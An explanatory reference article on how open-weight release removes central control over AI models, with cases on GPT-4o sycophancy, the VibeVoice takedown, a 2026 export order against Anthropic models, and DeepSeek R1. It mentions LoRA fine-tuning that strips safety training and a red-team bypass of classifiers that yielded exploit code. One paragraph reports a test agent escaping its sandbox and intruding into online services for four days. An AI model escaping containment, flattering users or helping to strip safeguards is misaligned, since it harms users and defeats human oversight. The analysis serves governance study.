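# Open-weight AI models and central governance: inspection, portability and local operation

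## Open weights and the means of governing a model from the centre

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and together they determine what it does. Meta's Llama models, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight. Most people know AI through hosted models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which run on servers the provider controls. Users reach them through a website, an app or an API (an interface through which other programs send requests).

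Whoever runs the servers can see who is using a model, change it quickly and switch it off. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these powers over every copy that other people hold. Publishing also lets a hospital run the model without sending patient records to an outside company, and lets a researcher examine the network itself as well as its answers. The governance problem arises because publishing the weights has both effects.

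### What weights are and how a model runs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To answer a question, the software turns the question's tokens into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic, mostly multiplication by the weights. This produces a probability for every possible next token, written p(next token | text so far; θ), where θ stands for all the weights. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Engineers call this process inference. It requires the weights, a description of the network's layout and a program that does the arithmetic, but not the training data or any contact with the developer.

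Weights are ordinary files, though large ones. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes Swiss models in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the larger model takes up about 140 gigabytes, which a fast home connection can download in an afternoon. Users often shrink a model through quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. At half a byte per weight, the larger model takes up 35 gigabytes.

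Training sets the weights in two broad stages. During pretraining, the network predicts the next token in enormous amounts of text (15 trillion tokens for the first Apertus models), and after each batch the software adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, the system rates them, and the weights change to make higher-rated responses more likely. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes largely from post-training, so it is also in the weights.

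Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further. One popular technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each original table of weights W unchanged and learns a small correction, the product of two thin tables B and A, so that the model runs on W + BA. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67 million numbers. For a correction of rank 16, B and A together contain 262,144, about 0.4% as many. This makes it cheap to adapt a model to a minority language or to legal drafting, but also to train away its refusals. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

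### Hosted, open-weight and open-source models

People often call any downloadable model "open source", but the term has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI that requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The Initiative reasoned that people need the developer's materials to exercise these freedoms, so a developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

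Most downloadable models fall short of that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that Meta's Llama models have restrictive licences and come with code for running them but not for training them. The report places the options for release on a scale. At the closed end, a developer keeps a model entirely to itself, as Google did with Flamingo. Next come access through an application, access through an API, and an API that also lets customers fine-tune. In all of these, the weights stay on the provider's machines. Open-weight release comes next, followed by releases that add the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use.

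Apertus 1.5 is among the most open models. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released its weights, training code, data pipelines and intermediate versions, and trained it on data that anyone can obtain. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that models this open are increasingly rare and still less capable than open-weight ones. The strongest downloadable models therefore usually come with little more than their weights.

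The categories overlap in one respect. Many companies host open-weight models, so many people use them through an API without downloading anything. These models are still open-weight because the host has no monopoly on them.

### Inspectability, portability and local operation

Inspectability is the ability of outsiders to examine a model's weights and internal activity as well as its answers. Outsiders can only send questions to a hosted model and read its replies. If they have the weights, researchers can record what happens inside the network while it produces an answer, or change one part and watch the effect, and auditors can attack the model with the same tools a criminal would use. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that open weights also help researchers repeat experiments. Companies regularly retire hosted models,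 and then nobody can repeat an experiment that relied on one.

However, a developer can release a model's weights and still disclose little about its pretraining. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the official documents of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. The 27 open-weight entries met 5.19 of the criteria on average, and the 14 open-source entries met 16.07. Part of that gap arises because the availability of code and data both determined a model's group and counted towards its score. Of the 27 open-weight entries, 23 gave the size of the training data, but only five explained how the developer had acquired it. None gave access to the training code or to data that others could reassemble. Newer releases do not always disclose more. Meta named the data sources for its first Llama model and the share of each, but its later reports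 give no equivalent breakdown.

Because of these gaps, a researcher can measure a bias in an open-weight model but cannot trace it to the data that caused it, and cannot rule out that the model scored well on a test because the questions were in its training data. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out that an organisation with only the weights also cannot rebuild the model on a different mix of data or with a different training objective. If the original developer stops publishing new versions, the organisation may reach a "dead end".

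Portability is the ability to copy a model and move it between machines, suppliers and countries. It makes customers less dependent on any one supplier. A customer who dislikes a host's prices can take the same weights to another host, and a customer whose supplier goes bankrupt still has the model. Portability also means that developers in places that could never afford to train a large model can build on one that somebody else paid for.

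Local operation means running a model on hardware that the user owns or rents, without the developer's involvement. People usually do this for privacy, particularly in healthcare and finance, where rules may forbid sending records to a third party. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), which examines a Reddit community devoted to running models at home, reports that people also cite offline use and the absence of unannounced updates.

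How much a developer can see of an open-weight model's use depends partly on where the model runs. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places. On the user's own machine, nobody else need know the model is running. On a general cloud service, such as Microsoft Azure, the cloud company has a record of the customer but no particular reason to know which model that customer runs. A dedicated model host, such as Together, does know, and a developer could ask it to help with monitoring. Obtaining a model to run at home also involves intermediaries. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes how Hugging Face has become central to local use by hosting the files, helping convert them to usable formats and building loading features into the programs that run them. A few points of leverage therefore remain, but other companies hold them, not the model's developer.

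### The means of central control

Central control is the power of one developer or authority over how everybody uses a model. For a hosted model, it has six parts.

- Identifying users. The provider issues accounts and can ask for a name, a payment card or proof of identity, in what banks call "know your customer" checks.
- Monitoring. Every request passes through the provider's servers, where software or staff can look for signs of abuse and slow down or suspend an account.
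- Refusing requests. The model may refuse because of its training, or separate filters may block the question or the answer.
- Updating. The provider replaces the model or changes its instructions, and every user gets the new version at once.
- Withdrawing. The provider cuts off one customer, one country or everybody.
- Assigning responsibility. One identifiable company runs the system, so regulators, courts and injured users know whom to approach.

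Toh and Jain give a similar list and observe that once somebody downloads a copy of a model, the developer loses each lever "with respect to that copy". They oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models, but Kapoor and colleagues, who are much more sympathetic to open release, give largely the same account. Their paper names five distinctive properties of open models. Three benefit users (wider access, easier customisation and local use), and the other two are that the developer cannot rescind access or monitor use. The two camps disagree about how much this loss of control matters.

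The table matches each property with a benefit and with the control that goes when the property arrives.

| Property | Benefit | Control it removes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectability | Outsiders can study the network and check the developer's claims | Refusals that training put into the model | Anyone who can read the weights has a copy to edit, and a little fine-tuning can undo the refusals |
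| Portability | Users can change supplier, or keep a model that its developer has abandoned | Withdrawing | Other people hold complete, working copies and can pass them on |
| Portability | Anyone can obtain a model and build on it | Identifying users | A copy that changes hands brings no account or registration with it |
| Portability | Developers worldwide can publish versions for their own languages and trades | Assigning responsibility | Several parties in several countries may have altered the version that caused harm |
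| Local operation | Sensitive data stays with its owner | Monitoring | Requests and answers never reach the developer's servers |
| Local operation | The owner decides how the system behaves | Filters around the model | Filters are separate programs, and the owner can leave them out |
| Local operation | The model does not change without warning | Updating | A new version takes effect only if the owner installs it |

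The first row needs explaining, because inspecting a model does not weaken anyone's control over it. A developer could in principle let outside researchers study the weights on its own premises and still be able to refuse requests. Once the weights are published, however, anyone who can read them can also change them.

Responsibility is the least settled of the six. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, which makes it hard to say who is accountable for a harm. Bengio and colleagues also find it unclear who should be held responsible when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes. The law could still assign liability to somebody, but it is hard in practice to find that person and prove what they changed.

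Control over hosted models is also incomplete. Providers see little of what customers finally do with the answers. Customers have also used fine-tuning APIs to override the safeguards of hosted models, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Beijing group Concordia AI wrote with the model developer Z.AI. Toh and Jain accept this but reply that a provider can detect the attack and revoke the customer's access, whereas nobody can do either for a downloaded copy.

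### A fault in a hosted model and in a downloaded one

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions. OpenAI later suspected a combination of changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. Before the launch, the model had done well in standard tests and a small trial group had liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have delayed the launch, and it released the update.

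The repair took a few days. The update began to reach users on Thursday, April 24, and had reached all of them by Friday. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the provider places before every conversation. This change reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday they began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then published an explanation and promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds for stopping a launch.

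Most of the six means of control played a part. OpenAI noticed the fault through monitoring, reduced it with one update, removed it by withdrawing the faulty version, and was the obvious party to answer for it. But central control had also spread the fault. OpenAI changed the model's behaviour for all its users within two days, and few of them could have known, since the company admits that it did not announce the update in advance. Someone running a downloaded model would have had the same model on Sunday as on Wednesday.

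Suppose the sycophantic model had been gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published for download in August 2025. Casper and colleagues, who draw this comparison, put its downloads from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. OpenAI would have had no usage data from the copies, so it would have learned of the fault from complaints or from outside researchers. The researchers would have had the advantage of unlimited time to test the exact file that people were using. Instead of Sunday night's quick remedy, OpenAI could only have recommended a new system prompt, and each operator would have decided whether to adopt it. For a lasting repair, OpenAI would have had to train corrected weights and publish them as a new version. Anyone who had fine-tuned the faulty version would have had to repeat that work on the new one or keep the fault.

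Bengio and colleagues point out that a host can roll out a fix universally, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anyone will install one. Some developers try to narrow this gap. Anyone who downloads Apertus must first accept a use policy, and the project uses this registration to send updates to the people who deploy the model. The project can therefore reach at least those who downloaded from the official page, but it cannot make them act on the updates.

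### Why removing the page does not remove the copies

The last resort is to take the model down, but this may achieve little, as the case of Microsoft's speech model VibeVoice-TTS shows. The model turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech with up to four voices. According to the project page of Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company released it on August 25, 2025, then found people using it in ways that conflicted with its stated purpose, and removed the code on September 5. A Hugging Face page called *vibevoice-models* still offered the largest version, which Microsoft had also removed. Its copy came from a user who had uploaded the weights on September 4.

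Deleting a download page stops the server from sending new copies but does not affect those already downloaded. These are complete and run without a connection to the server or permission from it, so the developer cannot switch them off. Microsoft could not rely on the licence either, because it had released this model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the material. A stricter licence would have given Microsoft grounds to complain to Hugging Face or to sue, but it would first have had to find each copy. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of the first Llama model only to approved researchers, but the weights were soon circulating on peer-to-peer networks, where no single host can take a file down.

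The mirror's page also says that the copy keeps Microsoft's protections, including an audible disclaimer, a hidden watermark and the logging of requests. But weights alone cannot log requests. Logging depends on the software used to run them, and whoever runs the copy chooses that software.

Acting quickly helps a developer only if nobody else has the file yet. Teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing* recounts that in April 2024 Microsoft researchers took down WizardLM-2, a language model, within hours of publishing it because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. A popular model can spread within a few hours, and the developer cannot count the copies afterwards. If a model is both hosted and downloadable, withdrawing it affects only the hosted version. In the autumn of 2025, Google removed its open-weight Gemma models from AI Studio, its hosted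 service for developers, after a complaint from Senator Marsha Blackburn. VentureBeat reported that she argued companies should shut models down "until you can control it". Google could not shut down the copies of Gemma that people had already downloaded to their own computers.

Taking a model's page down still has some value. Bengio and colleagues judge that removal from GitHub and Hugging Face is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still find a copy. Removal also slows the spread of new variants and alerts honest operators to a problem. Tse and colleagues describe open release as "one-directional" because a company can publish the weights of a closed model whenever it likes but cannot close a model whose weights are already public. An unsure developer therefore loses little beyond time by waiting, whereas it cannot undo a mistaken release.

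### Manageable and structural tension

How much the loss of control matters depends on what the uncontrolled copies can do. This reference calls the tension between open weights and central governance "manageable" if controls other than blocking release can keep the harm from those copies acceptable, and "structural" if only blocking release or restricting the hardware on which models run could do so. These are working definitions, not established terms. What counts as acceptable is a political judgement, so people who agree on every fact about a model may still disagree about which term applies.

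The controls that survive a release mostly work by reducing the number of people who use a bad copy. Some users install the fix, others never find the file once the main sites have dropped it, and hosts can refuse to serve it, but some people will still use the bad copy. The tension is therefore likely to be manageable where harm grows with the number of users. For example, a sycophantic chatbot harms the people who talk to it, and they have good reason to replace it. If one capable group with one copy could cause a catastrophe, a fix that 99% of operators install would be no defence, since that group would be in the remaining 1%. VibeVoice falls between these two cases. A fraudster needs only one copy of a voice-cloning tool and has no wish to update it, but each fraud is limited in size, and much depends on marginal risk, meaning what the release adds to the tools fraudsters already have.

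## June 2026: the order that switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the evening of June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, the company switched both off worldwide. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described this as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Four days later, a Chinese company published the weights of a strong model, and no such order could have recalled them.

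### From launch to return

Anthropic had launched both models on Tuesday, June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Fable 5 went on general sale with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block answers that could help an attacker. Anthropic set these classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who found a small gap in them would most likely reach only harmless material.

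Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found such a gap. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or pull the model, that the company had refused, and that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that a tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could find.

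The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on June 12. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The restriction took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users and left its older ones running. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the bypass only verbally.

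Anthropic then tested whether other models could produce the exploit demonstration obtained through the bypass. Every model it tried could, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but if it is correct, the government had withdrawn a hosted model over something people could already do with a downloaded one.

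On June 26 Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". For four days Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was back in use while Fable 5 stayed off. The government was relying on knowing who the users were. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

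In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that the company had also promised the government that it would look for security risks on its own initiative, work with officials on protocols for these and future models, and tell them of malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

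Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags customers' harmless requests more often during routine coding, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* records complaints within days that the model was refusing basic biology questions and restricting ordinary programming. It is unclear how much the change improved safety. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

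### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

American export law covers technology as well as goods. Under its "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's country. The Commerce Department normally imposes controls by publishing a rule and inviting comments. It can skip this process by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. Officials had already used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

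Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick named this risk in the letter. The order nevertheless covered all foreigners, including Canadians, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

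The legal question is what Anthropic would have exported. Rozenshtein considers three candidates: the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model. The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights never leave the provider's servers, so a control on them would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might need to repair the fault.

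The argument that answers are exports relies on the regulations' definition of technology, which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helped somebody build a controlled tool for cyberattacks might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter applied to the two models by name. He did not specify any kind of answer, or say which controlled items the answers would help to develop.

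The last issue is access, on which the department had to depart from its past advice. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that using software in the cloud is not an export as long as the customer does not receive the technology or source code. Businesses have relied on those opinions ever since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote use of controlled technology under export law. There would have been little need for the bill if the department already had that power.

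The government's best reply is that access lets the technology out slowly through distillation. A foreign laboratory can send a model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, copying some of its abilities without ever seeing the weights. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the runnable version as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious extraction should count for a chatbot if it does not count for ordinary software.

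Existing law therefore favours the critics, but no court has decided the point. Legion LegalTech, a software start-up with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that the firm dropped the case once access returned. The department can therefore use the same theory again. The difficulty with published weights is different, because they are plainly technology but the regulations exempt software that is already widely available.

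### Why one letter was enough

Every customer reached Fable 5 through Anthropic or the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The government needed to find only one firm, Anthropic, and did not have to trace any users. Anthropic was American, had a great deal to lose from penalties and could shut the models down in an evening. The order directly used two of the six means of central control: an identifiable party to hold responsible, and that party's power to withdraw the model.

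The order was about foreigners, but it also cut off Americans, including companies with no foreign staff, because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. It knew its customers' accounts but not their nationalities, and a customer's own software might pass requests from many people through one account. Access could be partly restored on June 26 because the government used a list of organisations instead of nationality.

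The full return depended on Anthropic being able to refuse requests and update its safeguards. It put the new classifier on its servers, and every request to Fable 5 then passed through it. Monitoring also helped. From the start, the company had required customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards, and it admits that this policy carries "real costs" with customers.

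Officials soon got a similar result without an order. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Axios reports that the company called the reviews unsustainable. According to Thomas and colleagues, critics thought the choice of "trusted" companies was unfair and opaque. A developer that hosts its own models has good reason to agree to such a request when it has just seen a competitor's models switched off.

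### GLM-5.2 and the limits of an order

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 while Fable 5 was offline. Accounts of the launch give two dates because Z.ai released the model in two stages (Willison, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, 2026). On June 13, the day after the order, Z.ai offered it to subscribers of its coding service, running it on its own servers, where it could still have switched the model off. On June 16 it published the weights, and CAISI (2026) uses this later date.

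After that, no one could recall the model. Z.ai had chosen the permissive MIT licence and advertised the release as having "no regional limits", as quoted by SemiAnalysis. By June 17, nine companies were offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers with hosts. Almost all charged $1.40 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for recent Claude Opus models.

Washington could have told American hosts to stop serving GLM-5.2, and Beijing could have told Z.ai to delete its page. Either measure would have made the model less convenient to obtain but, as with VibeVoice, would not have affected existing copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the same limit. A repair like Anthropic's would also have failed because, as CAISI notes, people who host the model themselves can get round its safeguards.

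The order still denied attackers some capability, because GLM-5.2 was weaker than Fable 5. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability on par with that of a Claude model released in February. Withholding a hosted model protects the public from whatever it can do that open models cannot. That gap may have been large for Mythos 5 with few safeguards, but there was apparently none for the behaviour in Amazon's report, since Kimi K2.7 could do the same.

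The security researcher Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks the government had its priorities backwards. Attackers who use a hosted model leave a record of their methods and targets on the provider's servers, and Saxe believes fear of exposure had deterred many of them. With GLM-5.2, they could work unobserved on eight high-end chips, rented or bought. Meanwhile, the order had deprived defenders of a more capable model that Anthropic's staff monitored around the clock. Axios reports that allied countries lost some of their cyber defence capacity when Mythos 5 was switched off.

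### What providers catch and what they miss

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, is the best evidence on what that watching achieves. It describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and weapons development. One group, whose targets and methods Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

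Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. In one, they took more than a terabyte from a technology provider. In another, an affiliate broke into a software company and extracted the data of about 200 of its customers.

Anthropic ended this activity, adjusted its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared its findings with the authorities and other companies. Nobody could do the same for a model running on a criminal's own machine. By the time Anthropic acted, however, the victims in several cases had already lost their data. Identity checks also failed when attackers held somebody else's credentials. One attacker used a stolen API key for about three weeks, during which the account would have looked like a legitimate business's.

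These cases weaken Saxe's claim about deterrence, because spies and extortionists used Claude even though it kept records, but they support his point about exposure, because those records let Anthropic reconstruct what the attackers did. The report would not include people whom the monitoring deterred or missed. The same caution applies to Anthropic's finding that, apart from one instance of illicit distillation, nobody in these cases had misused Fable or Mythos models. Strong safeguards may explain this, but Fable 5 had also been on sale for only part of the period.

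In July 2026, OpenAI had a different kind of failure during one of its own tests. An AI agent running on an unreleased model, GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main distributor of open weights, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) adds that the models operated unchecked for four days, targeted a customer of another AI company and got into at least four other online services with exposed logins.

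OpenAI had full technical control. It held the only authorised copy of the weights, ran the test and could stop it without consulting customers. Lieu and a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, responded with a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. A government power to order a shutdown could help if a company refused to act. It would not by itself have shortened those four days, because someone would still have had to notice that the model needed stopping.

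### Two readings of the June order

Some observers took the episode as evidence that governments can control hosted models. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Reuters that lifting the curbs showed there was now a process for setting standards for American models. The speed of events supports the broader claim. The government took one evening to stop a model with hundreds of millions of potential users, got a new safeguard within three weeks and then let the model return, which no regulator could have done with GLM-5.2.

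Lutnick never published a test that Fable 5 had failed or a safety level that it had to reach. Fortune (2026) reports that he said officials had spent two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests, which gives other developers little guidance. Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute with a transparent process based on technical facts. It also warned that recalling models over narrow bypasses of their safeguards would halt nearly all new releases, because every safeguard in the industry has some.

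Legion's lawyers drew the opposite lesson. Their colleague Diana Shutzer said that, without clear rules, every company building on American AI faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Legion claimed each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive. Legion made this claim as a litigant, about a product that had been available for three days, and Claude Opus 4.8 remained available throughout. Most customers could probably have switched to an older or rival model and worked less well for a few weeks.

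There is stronger evidence for the fear of arbitrary use. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to run weapons without human control. Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, publicly celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein notes reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. This does not prove that the order was a punishment, but a foreign ministry or bank deciding what to depend on needs to know whether it could lose access again, whatever the motive, and Lutnick's letter of June 30 leaves that possible. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that other countries now have a strong incentive to build their own frontier models or find less restrictive suppliers.

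Open weights reduce this dependence but do not always remove it. A company that rents GLM-5.2 from an American host can still lose that host to a US government order, though it can move the same model to another host. Only an organisation that runs its own copy on its own hardware is safe from such an order, and in June 2026 it would have had to accept a weaker model and secure it itself.

Both readings are right about the shutdown itself. It worked, and the people who depended on the models had no say. What the order could protect against depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* anticipates that Washington may one day judge a Chinese open-weight model too dangerous for the public. On the day the controls ended, Harris said it was still unclear how the administration would handle equally dangerous abilities in less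 guarded models from China. With such a model, Washington would have no company like Anthropic to send an order to.

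## DeepSeek R1: the app was blocked and the weights stayed in use

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek offered it as a free chatbot on a website and a phone app, and also published the weights under the MIT licence. Within weeks, data-protection authorities in Italy and South Korea had acted against the chatbot. The authorities could contact the company that ran it, and in South Korea DeepSeek changed how it handled people's data. Neither authority's action applied to the copies of R1 that others were running.

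### Two regulators and one app

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on January 28 to ask how it handled personal data. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek's two companies replied that they had not entered the Italian market, had removed the app from Italian app stores, and were not subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Garante called this reply "entirely unsatisfactory" in its press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). On January 30 it imposed a "definitive limitation" on processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect, and opened an investigation.

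The GDPR covers companies outside the EU if they offer services to people inside it. The Garante found that DeepSeek did, because its website still worked in Italy and registered users could log in. It also found that the privacy policy was only in English and did not give the legal basis for each use of data, which made it hard for people to exercise their rights. DeepSeek kept the data in China without the security guarantees that the GDPR requires, and it had appointed no representative in the EU. The Garante treated DeepSeek's evasive reply as a further breach, of the duty to cooperate. These findings concern the "DeepSeek service", and the order does not mention the weights.

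DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, and on its recommendation stopped new downloads of the app on February 15, a month after launching it there. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) summarises the findings the commission published in April. DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking for consent or disclosing the transfers. One of the Chinese companies was Volcano, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance. Volcano received the text of users' prompts and details of their devices. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's cloud services to improve security and the user experience. The commission considered it unnecessary to send the prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on April 10.

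The commission estimated that DeepSeek might have improperly transferred the data of about 1.5 million users. That figure looks like 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days, which would count regular users many times.

IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* explains that Korean law allows data to be sent abroad but generally requires notice and consent, or equivalent safeguards. Nam Seok, who led the investigation, acknowledged that ChatGPT also sends data overseas, but said in Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) that DeepSeek had not told users or obtained their permission. The operator of a hosted service can correct this by notifying users and asking for their consent.

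DeepSeek corrected most of it quickly. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that the app returned to Korean stores on April 28 with a privacy policy in Korean and an option for users to keep their prompts out of training. But the commission had not yet verified that Volcano had deleted the prompts it already held. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on November 27, 2025.

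The position in Italy is less clear. ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on hallucinations* reports that the service returned after DeepSeek took corrective measures and made commitments on data protection. This account comes from a consumer organisation, not from the Garante, but DeepSeek clearly serves Italians again. In a separate case, the competition authority (AGCM, 2026) got DeepSeek to agree to permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window that the model may make things up.

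The Italian order also shows that a government cannot always control a hosted model. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours because it was an American company facing American penalties. DeepSeek denied that European law applied to it, and its website was still open to registered users in Italy on the day of the Italian order.

### The same weights on other machines

On the day the Garante issued its order, Amazon announced that customers could run R1 on its cloud. Microsoft had added the model to Azure the day before, and the search company Perplexity soon offered it from servers in the United States and Europe. None of these companies needed to send prompts to DeepSeek.

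Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing in May 2025 that employees were not allowed to use the DeepSeek app. He was worried about data going to China and propaganda in the answers. Microsoft still sold access to R1 on its own servers. The head of the Korean commission made a similar distinction while the app was suspended. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws* quotes him as calling companies' use of open-source models "something to be encouraged", provided that agencies watched for security problems.

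Most private users ran a smaller model than the full R1, which has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, these take up nearly 700 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. DeepSeek therefore also published six "distilled" models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. It made them by fine-tuning existing Qwen models from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta on about 800,000 examples generated with R1. Someone who runs "R1" on a laptop is usually running a Qwen or Llama model trained on R1's output. This makes no difference to privacy, but a finding about a distilled model may not hold for the full R1.

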